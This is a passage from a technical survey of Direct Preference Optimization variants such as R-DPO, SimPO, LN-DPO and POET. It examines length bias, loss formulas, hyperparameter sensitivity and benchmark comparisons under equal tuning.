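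The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset with about 31,000 judgements by 227 human annotators. When one answer was much longer than the other, annotators preferred it about 73% of the time. The table gives average answer lengths and a measure called the held-out gap, both averaged over three training runs. The gap is the accuracy with which the implicit reward predicts human choices on pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on other pairs.

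| Method | Tokens, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gap | Tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's on the smaller model and about the same length on the larger one. This can happen because SamPO only equalises the number of tokens the loss counts from each answer in a pair, so the policy can still learn to favour longer answers if annotators usually prefer them.

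R-DPO removed most of DPO's extra length, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that it overshot, because the negative gap suggests a bias towards shorter answers. However, a gap of zero isn't necessarily the right target, because pairs that differ in length may be easier or harder to judge for good reasons. Ferrara and colleagues also tested only two values of $\alpha$. At 0.02, which they describe as the published setting, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens. A value below 0.005 might have matched BA-DPO's lengths, so BA-DPO's clearest advantage is that it needs less tuning.

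### When longer answers are better

Using a length penalty means assuming that extra words are worth less than people's preferences suggest, but a proof or a set of instructions may need them. Under R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.01$, a 100-token explanation is worthwhile only if it adds more than 1 to the reward, which means that people must prefer the longer answer more than 73% of the time. The penalty is the same for a necessary step in a calculation as for a repeated paragraph of the same length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity are different, and suggest training a reward model to detect verbosity directly.

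LD-DPO worked better when it discounted the extra tokens than when it ignored them completely, which is some evidence that those tokens carry useful information. The best value of $\kappa$ was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that more capable models learn more from the content of a long answer and are less misled by its length.

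Some reward models already overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, penalise verbosity and can prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. If such a model labels the pairs for DPO, adding R-DPO's penalty would make the problem worse.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with a reward that fell as answers got longer. The answers became shorter, but expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. This experiment didn't use DPO, but Ferrara and colleagues saw something similar with R-DPO. At $\alpha = 0.02$,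 70% of answers used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under plain DPO.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to exploiting a different bias. They recommend measuring several features, such as confidence and sycophancy, in the trained model's own answers. A lower average length and a good score on existing preference data aren't enough to detect such a shift.

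Another approach lets the user decide how long an answer should be. Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) discusses alongside SamPO, adds length limits to the training prompts and then applies DPO. The model learns to follow a stated limit, so the developer doesn't have to choose a single length penalty for all prompts.

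## Scoring answers by average log-probability

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO keep DPO's log-ratios but change how much an answer's extra tokens count. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), proposed by Meng and colleagues, replaces the log-ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token under the policy, so it needs no reference model.

### SimPO's loss and its margin

Write the average log-probability of an answer as

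$$a_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

SimPO's reward is $\beta\, a_\theta(x,y)$, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, a_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, a_\theta(x,y_l) - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Here $\beta$ only scales the reward, because there is no KL penalty for it to control. Meng and colleagues usually set $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, far above DPO's typical 0.1, because it multiplies an average log-probability instead of a sum.

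Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −60, while the rejected answer has 50 tokens and a total of −40. The totals favour the rejected answer by 20. The averages are −0.6 and −0.8, so they favour the preferred answer. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the rewards are −1.2 and −1.6, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(-1.2 + 1.6 - 1) = -\log\sigma(-0.6) \approx 1.04.$$

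The policy ranks this pair correctly, but the preferred answer's average log-probability is only 0.4 higher than the rejected answer's, and the margin requires a difference of $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$. At that difference, the geometric mean of the preferred answer's token probabilities is about 65% higher than the rejected answer's.

Dividing by length matters more here than in DPO. Each token adds a negative number to an answer's log-probability, so longer answers nearly always have lower totals. DPO subtracts the reference model's total, which offsets most of this effect. As *ξ-DPO* (2026) points out, simply deleting the reference model leaves the two rewards unbalanced whenever the answers differ in length. If the preferred answer is longer, the policy can then rank it first only by inflating the probabilities of long answers, which Meng and colleagues warn can make its output degenerate.

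### How the gradient differs from DPO's

SimPO's gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)\right],$$

$$s_\theta = \sigma\Big(\beta\, a_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta\, a_\theta(x,y_w) + \gamma\Big).$$

DPO pushes every token in a pair with the same strength, so the longer answer contributes more to the update. SimPO divides the push on each token by the length of the answer it belongs to. In the example, $s_\theta$ is 0.65, and the push is 0.013 for each of the preferred answer's 100 tokens and 0.026 for each of the rejected answer's 50.

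DPO initially gives every pair a weight of 0.5, but SimPO's initial weight depends on how the starting model ranks the pair. If $\gamma = 1$ and the rejected answer's reward is higher by 1, the weight is 0.88. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2, the weight is 0.27. SimPO therefore initially gives the most weight to pairs where the starting model ranks the rejected answer higher, including any that are mislabeled.

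The margin keeps pressure on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Without it, the weight of the last pair would be 0.12 instead of 0.27. The weight is still one half when the lead reaches $\gamma/\beta$, and it approaches zero gradually as the lead grows. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the pressure ends at $\gamma/\beta$, and that it makes a model overconfident whether or not its answers are true. DPO's loss has no stopping point either, and the preference label is the only source of information about truth in both losses. SimPO's scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose in all four of the original settings, but that benchmark doesn't measure overconfidence.

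If the two answers have the same length, SimPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's, with a different weight. SimPO can therefore also lower the preferred answer's probability, especially in near-identical pairs such as "2+2=4" and "2+2=5". Meng and colleagues found that a larger margin reduced the average log-probability of preferred answers. As the margin increased, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

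### Whether average log-probability guides generation

Meng and colleagues' main argument for the new reward is that the reward DPO optimizes in training differs from the quantity that guides generation. DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model, but the reference model plays no part when the trained policy writes an answer. They say that generation approximately follows the average log-probability, and *SLIME* (2026) repeats the claim. Among the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly in Meng and colleagues' DPO model, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected answer.

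The disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, because DPO's optimal policy reweights the reference model and can still give the worse answer a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a probability of 90% and the preferred one 10%, and the preferred answer has a true reward that is higher by 1. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 23%. Its probability has more than doubled, as intended, but it is still the less likely answer.

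Average log-probability doesn't directly determine which answer a model samples either. Beam search, which develops several partial answers at once, often uses it to choose among finished candidates. But a chat model normally draws one token at a time, so its chance of producing a particular answer depends on the total log-probability. In the earlier example, the preferred answer has the higher average, but the model is about 500 million times ($e^{20}$) more likely to write the rejected one. Meng and colleagues generated their evaluation answers without calculating an average over the whole answer. They sampled at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 for AlpacaEval 2, and for Arena-Hard they used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step.

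Total log-probability is also a poor guide, because there are vastly more possible long answers than short ones, so each long answer is improbable. Averaging over tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable, which is a better reason to use the average than any match with how answers are sampled.

### Results in four settings

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing preference pairs. In the "Instruct" settings, they started from the developers' instruction-tuned models. They sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from these models and used PairRM to select the best and worst as a preference pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with average answer lengths, in characters, in brackets.

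| Setting | Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% (914) | 15.1% (1,477) | 17.4% (1,335) | 21.5% (1,868) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% (1,676) | 26.8% (1,808) | 27.3% (1,784) | 32.1% (2,193) |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% (1,082) | 18.2% (1,585) | 17.6% (1,529) | 22.0% (1,795) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% (1,920) | 40.3% (1,883) | 41.1% (1,854) | 44.7% (1,825) |

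SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points and R-DPO by 3.6 to 4.8. On Arena-Hard, its lead over DPO ranged from 1.2 points on Llama-3-Instruct to 7.5 on Llama-3-Base. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO had identical scores in all four settings. SimPO also had more chances to find good hyperparameters, because its search covered 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, while DPO's covered only three values of $\beta$. Both searches used the same four learning rates.

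Better preference labels raised win rates more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in the Llama-3-Instruct setting, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%. With the new labels, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO led only after the length correction because its answers were shorter, averaging 1,777 characters compared with DPO's 2,000.

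Their strongest model started from Google's Gemma 2 9B. SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, compared with 67.8% for DPO, but the two were almost level on Arena-Hard, at 59.1% and 58.9%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote, SimPO raised the Gemma model from 36th place to 25th. This is evidence that SimPO improved the model for users, but Meng and colleagues didn't submit the DPO version for comparison.

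### Length normalisation, the margin and efficiency

To find out which parts of the loss matter, Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation and the margin in turn.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO in both settings and produced long, repetitive passages. Removing the margin reduced performance less, especially on Mistral-Instruct, where the best margin was only 0.3. SimPO without the margin still did better than DPO.

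The SimPO paper also reports the Spearman correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which was close to the starting model's. DPO's log-ratio therefore offsets some of the effect of length, but less than dividing by length does.

A lower correlation didn't produce shorter answers. DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's on Llama-3-Instruct and shorter in the other three settings. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers were twice as long as the starting model's. Papers such as *SteadyThought* (2026) describe SimPO as mitigating length bias, but dividing by length only removes the advantage that comes from adding up more tokens. As with SamPO, the policy can still learn to write longer answers if they are more often labelled as preferred.

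As further evidence against length exploitation, Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. It was higher in three of the four settings, but on Mistral-Instruct it was 32.1%, compared with a raw rate of 34.8%. DPO's length-controlled rate was higher than its raw rate in all four settings.

Without a reference model, SimPO also took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation on eight H100 GPUs and used about 10% less memory per GPU. Developers can get the same memory saving with DPO by calculating the reference model's log-probabilities separately, since the reference model and the pairs don't change during training.

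### Drift, learning rates and mathematics

SimPO's loss doesn't penalize the policy for moving away from its starting model. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence on preferred answers, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of large models. They acknowledge that the policy could, in principle, reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

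The learning rate thus has to partly replace the missing penalty. After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported declines on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers then trained Llama-3-Instruct at three learning rates and tested the resulting models on GSM8K and MMLU without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
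|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The model with the best chat score lost 21 points on GSM8K. Training with SimPO at half the learning rate preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by nine points. A developer who looked only at the chat benchmark would choose the model that had lost the most mathematical ability. Gemma 2 didn't show this trade-off. Its GSM8K score stayed between 87.4% and 88.3% at the three learning rates tested, and Meng and colleagues don't know why the two models differ.

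Both SimPO and DPO can lower math scores. When Llama-3-Instruct was trained on the original PairRM labels and tested with worked examples in the prompt, its GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to 50.7 under SimPO and to 49.8 under DPO. SimPO did clearly worse than DPO on Llama-3-Base, where the score fell from 46.3 to 31.5 under SimPO and to 38.7 under DPO. Meng and colleagues mention likelihood displacement as one possible cause.

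Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answer raised SimPO's GSM8K score on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels from 55.7 to 64.1, but lowered its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. The strength of the added loss may explain part of this drop. The paper's formula doesn't divide it by answer length, whereas the gradient of SimPO's loss with respect to the log-probability of a 300-token preferred answer is at most $\beta/300$ in magnitude, or 0.033 at the $\beta = 10$ used here. Unless its coefficient is very small, the SFT loss will dominate training.

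*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tested SimPO's sensitivity to these settings on a weaker model, Pythia 1B, trained on TL;DR summaries with several margins. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works for DPO, every SimPO run over-optimised, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO performed much better at $2\times10^{-7}$. A learning rate that works for DPO may therefore be too high for SimPO.

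### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

DPO follows from RLHF's objective, but Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO without a comparable derivation. Çağatan and Akgün supply part of one by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

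(They write $\alpha$ for $\beta$.) Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many answers. The steps that led to DPO now give an optimal policy proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,|y_w|\,a_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,|y_l|\,a_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)\Big],$$

where $|y|\,a_\theta(x,y)$ is an answer's total log-probability. This is DPO's loss with a reference model that considers every possible answer equally likely. It is also SimPO's loss without length normalisation and the margin, both of which Çağatan and Akgün add afterwards as practical modifications.

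The derivation therefore explains how a loss can do without a reference model, but not why SimPO works well, since length normalisation made the largest difference in the ablations. Length normalisation also breaks a step in the argument. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only because $\beta$ is the same for both answers. Dividing $\beta$ by each answer's length leaves a remainder of

$$\beta\log Z(x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right),$$

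which is zero only if the lengths are equal or $Z(x) = 1$.

Çağatan and Akgün then asked whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps writing new answers. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts from TL;DR. A separate reward model scored each summary, and the policy received

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

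where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. With the usual KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With the entropy bonus, the models over-optimised at that rate. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest model improved on its SFT version, but it did just as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version at any of the settings tried, including a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$. The largest model trained stably at $10^{-7}$.

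A KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back towards the reference model. An entropy bonus grows as the policy's answers become less probable, so it can reward further drift. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

These experiments use a reward model instead of preference pairs and have no target margin, so they don't test SimPO's loss online. Each configuration also ran only once. The experiments show that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a KL penalty when the policy can search for new ways to exploit a reward model. SimPO ordinarily trains on fixed pairs, which don't allow this search. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and margin provide some of the stability that a reference model provides online.

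### Dividing DPO's log-ratios by length

Length normalisation doesn't require dropping the reference model. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, call the version that keeps it LN-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_{\text{ref}}(x,y_w)\big) - \beta\big(a_\theta(x,y_l) - a_{\text{ref}}(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

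Here $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-probability under the reference model, so each inner bracket is an answer's log-ratio divided by its length. In the earlier example where every token's log-ratio is 0.1, neither answer gains from its length. $\beta$ has to change with the scale of the reward. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses $\beta = 5$. For a 50-token answer, this gives each token's log-ratio the same coefficient as ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, while for a 500-token answer the coefficient is a tenth of that.

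Separating the policy's log-probabilities from the reference model's shows how close LN-DPO is to SimPO. It has the same loss, except that the fixed margin $\gamma$ becomes

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\, a_{\text{ref}}(x,y_w) - \beta\, a_{\text{ref}}(x,y_l).$$

The margin is large for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly by a wide gap, and negative for pairs that it ranks incorrectly. At the start of training, the margin offsets the policy's own gap, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Compared with SimPO, LN-DPO puts more weight on pairs whose labels agree with the reference model's ranking and less on pairs whose labels contradict it. Ahrabian and colleagues argue that this could make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels.

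On Mistral-Base, length normalisation accounts for nearly all of SimPO's advantage over DPO. Meng and colleagues found that adding it to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, just short of SimPO's 21.5%. But on Mistral-Instruct, it lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. They point out that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths in the Mistral-Instruct dataset, while the Mistral-Base dataset had a strong length bias. This explains why normalisation didn't help on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it lowered the win rate or why SimPO reached 32.1% there.

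Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model. They trained it on one safety dataset, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model. At each method's best settings, the average scores were close. LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO's were 23% shorter. LN-DPO's KL divergence from the SFT model was 26% lower than DPO's, and SimPO's was 21% lower. The researchers recommend LN-DPO where departing from the SFT model could damage other abilities, but they didn't test those abilities, and LN-DPO's KL divergence was only slightly lower than SimPO's.

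A developer can also combine the two kinds of margin. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RAINBOW PO*, subtract

$$\omega\,\gamma_{\text{ref}} + (1-\omega)\,\gamma$$

from the gap between the two length-normalised rewards. (They write $\alpha$ for $\omega$.) At $\omega = 0$ this is SimPO, and at $\omega = 1$ it is LN-DPO. They interpret SimPO's fixed margin as a stand-in for a reference model, because adding a margin to ordinary DPO, which already has one, steadily reduced its win rate. Meng and colleagues also found no benefit from adding a margin to DPO.

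On Llama 3 8B Instruct, length normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%, and mixing the margins raised it to 47.5%. Zhao and colleagues also changed the warm-up schedule and the weighting of pairs, and reached 51.7% after three passes through the data, compared with 48.4% for SimPO. After a single pass, the full method and SimPO were level at about 48%. Removing the mixed margin from the full method lowered the win rate by only 1.1 points, so other differences must account for most of its lead over SimPO.

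### Variants that change the margin or the tokens

Çağatan and Akgün list several successors to SimPO from 2025. AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's reward, γ-PO adapts the margin to each pair, and AMoPO extends SimPO to several objectives. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) keeps SimPO's score for each pair but generalises the loss applied to it. *ConfPO* (2025) starts from SimPO's reward and uses the policy's confidence to choose which tokens to train on.

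Two papers focus on how much influence each pair should have. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measures how far a pair's margin shrinks under a pessimistic perturbation. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version with length-normalised log-ratios. It keeps the reference model, sets the margin according to the strength of the stated preference, and divides the result by an estimate of uncertainty.

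An average also gives every token equal weight, although early tokens affect everything that follows. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that SimPO's training objective therefore still doesn't match how models generate text. If an answer's first few words commit it to a wrong explanation, the model may never reach the better ending it learned in training. Yet in a 300-token answer, the first ten tokens have only a thirtieth of the weight in SimPO's average.

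Their remedy, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. This could remove the part that made the preferred answer better. To check, the researchers had models complete the shortened answers and scored the results with ArmoRM. The original ranking held in 91% to 99% of cases.

| Method | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard |
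|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| DPO with POET | 24.7% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| SimPO with POET | 24.2% | 33.8% | 14.8% |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. Once both answers in a pair had the same length, DPO caught up with SimPO on Mistral-Base, which again suggests that SimPO's lead there came from its handling of length. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO stayed ahead on AlpacaEval 2 but was far behind DPO on Arena-Hard, where Meng and colleagues had found it 7.5 points ahead.

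These gains may not come from POET's focus on early tokens, because cutting the longer answer also removes its length advantage. With DPO's loss, POET amounts to LD-DPO at $\kappa = 0$, which did worse than partial discounting in Liu, Bai and colleagues' tests. A comparison with SamPO could help separate the two explanations, since SamPO equalises the token counts without favouring early tokens, but in these results Xiao, Chen and colleagues compare POET only with standard DPO and SimPO.

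## How the variants compare under equal tuning

Most of the evidence for DPO's variants comes from the people who designed them. They often tried more settings for their own loss than for the losses they compared it with, as happened with SimPO and LD-DPO. Comparisons that treat the losses more equally tend to find smaller differences, and they differ on which loss is best.

### Adding one component at a time

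Zhao and colleagues built a new method, RainbowPO, by testing parts of existing losses on the same model and data. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three passes over pairs of its own answers, ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. For each new component, they searched for the best setting but kept the learning rate the same. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B then judged the results separately on AlpacaEval 2.

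The table shows how many points each component added to the length-controlled win rate, first on top of plain DPO and then on top of DPO with length normalisation.

| Component | DPO, GPT-4 judge | DPO, Llama judge | Length-normalised DPO, GPT-4 judge | Length-normalised DPO, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.4 | +3.6 | – | – |
| Margin mixed from the reference model's and a fixed one | −1.7 | +2.9 | +3.2 | +0.5 |
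| Weighting pairs by the reference model's confidence | −0.7 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Rejection sampling | +1.0 | +1.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Fixed margin on top of the reference model | −0.2 | +1.2 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| IPO's squared loss | −2.4 | +0.4 | – | – |
| Likelihood term on the preferred answer | – | – | −4.4 | −1.0 |

Length normalisation has the best record. Rejection sampling also helped plain DPO under both judges, but it slightly hurt results once length normalisation was added. This is a narrow test of RSO, because the pairs already came from the model's own answers and only the filter was new. The two judges disagreed about whether each of the other four components helped plain DPO.

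Many of these differences are close in size to the measurement error. The standard error of a length-controlled win rate was about 0.75 points with GPT-4 as the judge, so two models need to differ by roughly two points for the gap to be clear, even before counting variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose components and settings, then reported the final method's score on the same 805 prompts, which favours whatever they tuned most. Weighting the pairs, the last addition to RainbowPO, raised its win rate by 3.1 points with GPT-4 as the judge but by only 0.6 with Llama 3 70B.

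Tuning DPO itself removed much of the variants' advantage. When Zhao and colleagues tuned plain DPO's hyperparameters further in a later comparison, its win rate rose from 41.9% to 43.7%, 0.6 points below the length-normalised version. Training length also mattered. SimPO led DPO by 10 points (48.0% to 38.0%) after one pass through the data, but by 4.8 points after three passes and extra tuning for both. The gap narrowed because DPO improved a good deal while SimPO hardly changed, so a comparison after one pass would exaggerate the difference.

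### Eight losses at their best settings

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison without proposing a new method. They tuned eight losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ for each and usually three or four learning rates. For SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B, they used only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$, because SimPO's inventors had already tuned it on similar data. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

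ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) scores an answer by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. It uses no reference model and originally combined its preference loss with SFT in a single stage. In that form, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then used only the preference part of the loss, it reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term in the loss after the separate SFT stage gave 13.4%.

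This may explain why ORPO came last in Zhao and colleagues' one-pass comparison, 15 points behind DPO. They started from an instruction-tuned model, where ORPO's SFT term seems to do harm. That term is probably the cause of the poor result, rather than ORPO's use of the odds ratio as a score.

On Reddit TL;DR, preference training mattered much more than the choice of loss. Models trained with seven of the eight tuned losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the model trained with the eighth won 87.2%. The SFT model won 35.6%. GPT-4o judged 500 summaries from each model, so the win rates of the preference-trained models each have a standard error of a little over one point.

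To test without a judge, they trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and two years of the AIME competition.

| Training | Type of loss | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 29.7% | 32.8% |
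| SimPO | Pairwise | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28.4% | 30.8% |

Plain DPO had the highest average at both sizes. It scored 8 to 9 points above the SFT model, while the best and worst losses differed by about 2 points. SimPO came last among the pairwise losses even though its search covered eleven values of $\beta$ and several margins. Its best $\beta$ was 20, the highest tried, so a higher value might have improved its results. IPO nearly matched DPO, and on Mistral 7B it had the highest length-controlled win rate of the eight losses on AlpacaEval 2. Its poor results in other papers may therefore come partly from the settings they used.

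The best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.05 or 0.1 in mathematics but between 0.003 and 0.01 in the three chat experiments. Chat comparisons that run DPO only at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 are likely to underestimate its performance.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences to whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss has one term that pushes the preferred answer's score up and another that pushes the rejected answer's score down. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%, with confidence intervals of about two points either way. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, the pairwise-pointwise division produced the largest difference on every metric at this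 size. Results on the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

They also compared the two kinds of loss using the same score in each, which is a cleaner test. With the score from AlphaPO, a successor to SimPO, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 31.6% in mathematics under the pairwise loss and 29.2% under the pointwise loss. On the smaller Qwen model, the gap was only 0.2 points.

The researchers' explanation is a hypothesis supported by small artificial experiments. When the scores of both answers to a prompt rise by the same amount, a pairwise loss doesn't change, but a pointwise loss does. A pointwise loss therefore also trains the model to adjust the average score for each prompt, which uses capacity that could have gone into ranking difficult pairs. The difference should appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and can't make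 use of extra capacity on very hard ones.

Pointwise losses, which act on each answer separately, did no better than DPO in mathematics, where likelihood displacement should do the most damage. This complicates the argument that DPO suffers from displacement because its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Controlling each answer's probability may also have drawbacks.

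SPPO and SPACE, which both use a separate term for each answer, improved more steadily than their pairwise counterparts. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Gorbatovski and colleagues, but they limit it to fixed datasets, while SPPO and SPACE train on new answers in each round.

### Twenty variants at one setting

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 20 losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with five training runs for each. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and Li measured accuracy on GSM8K. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Li found no other loss significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest at 53.9%, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

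This rules out large gains but not the modest ones that most inventors claim. DPO's own score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs each and Li's strict threshold, a variant with the same spread would have needed to lead DPO by about 6 points to count as significant. The list also includes losses called RDPO and DPOP, but Li describes RDPO as a "robust divergence penalty" and DPOP as preference-weighted optimisation, so they may not be the length penalty and DPO-Positive loss explained in earlier sections.

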